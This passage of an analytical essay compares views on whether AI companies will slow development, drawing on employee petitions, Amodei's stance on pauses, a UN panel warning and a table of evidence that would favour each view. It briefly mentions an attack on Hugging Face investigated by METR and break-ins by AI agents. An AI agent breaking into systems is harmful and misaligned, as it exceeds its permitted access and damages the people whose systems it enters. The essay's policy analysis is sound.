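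Supporters of restraint see people acting on a warning before anyone was hurt. More than a thousand employees asked for a slower pace in their own industry, and Amodei came to support a slowdown, though he had considered an earlier pause pointless. This is better evidence of reasoning than the American decision on biological weapons. But it does not yet show that anyone will give up much, because Anthropic expects to train its model in January.

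On the third view, voluntary promises were always likely to achieve little, and the useful proposals would let companies check on each other or make racing less profitable. But the right terms depend on whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Dasdan cites one model of AI development that can be either, depending on its parameter values. If the leaders really believe that racing could kill everyone, they may need only reliable information about one another, but if they mostly fear losing the race, they will need penalties too.

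The attack on Hugging Face is close to the kind of failure that supporters of trial and error hope for, because people survived it and METR could investigate it and publish the results. Amodei's argument that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little also fits their view. The UN panel's warning counts against their view, because the next failure might come from a much more capable system before anyone has corrected the first.

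Later events could help to separate these readings:

| Position | Would count in its favour | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition decides | Anthropic ends its delay early because a rival has gained ground | All the leading companies hold back a profitable system for many months |
| Societies can choose restraint | A company or government gives up a valuable system without an accident or a penalty to force it | Every pause ends as soon as a competitor moves ahead |
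| Agreements need the right incentives | An agreement with outside checks lasts while unchecked promises lapse | Unchecked promises hold for years, or a well-checked agreement collapses anyway |
| Trial and error works better | Break-ins by AI agents become rarer and milder as the agents become more capable | The same kind of failure recurs and does much more harm |

The cause of some slowdowns in AI development would be hard to identify. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5 per cent of American national income in 2027. If investors stopped funding it, development might slow sharply without anyone having chosen restraint. Researchers would need the companies' internal records from before the slowdown to tell whether they slowed because of an argument about danger or a shortage of money.
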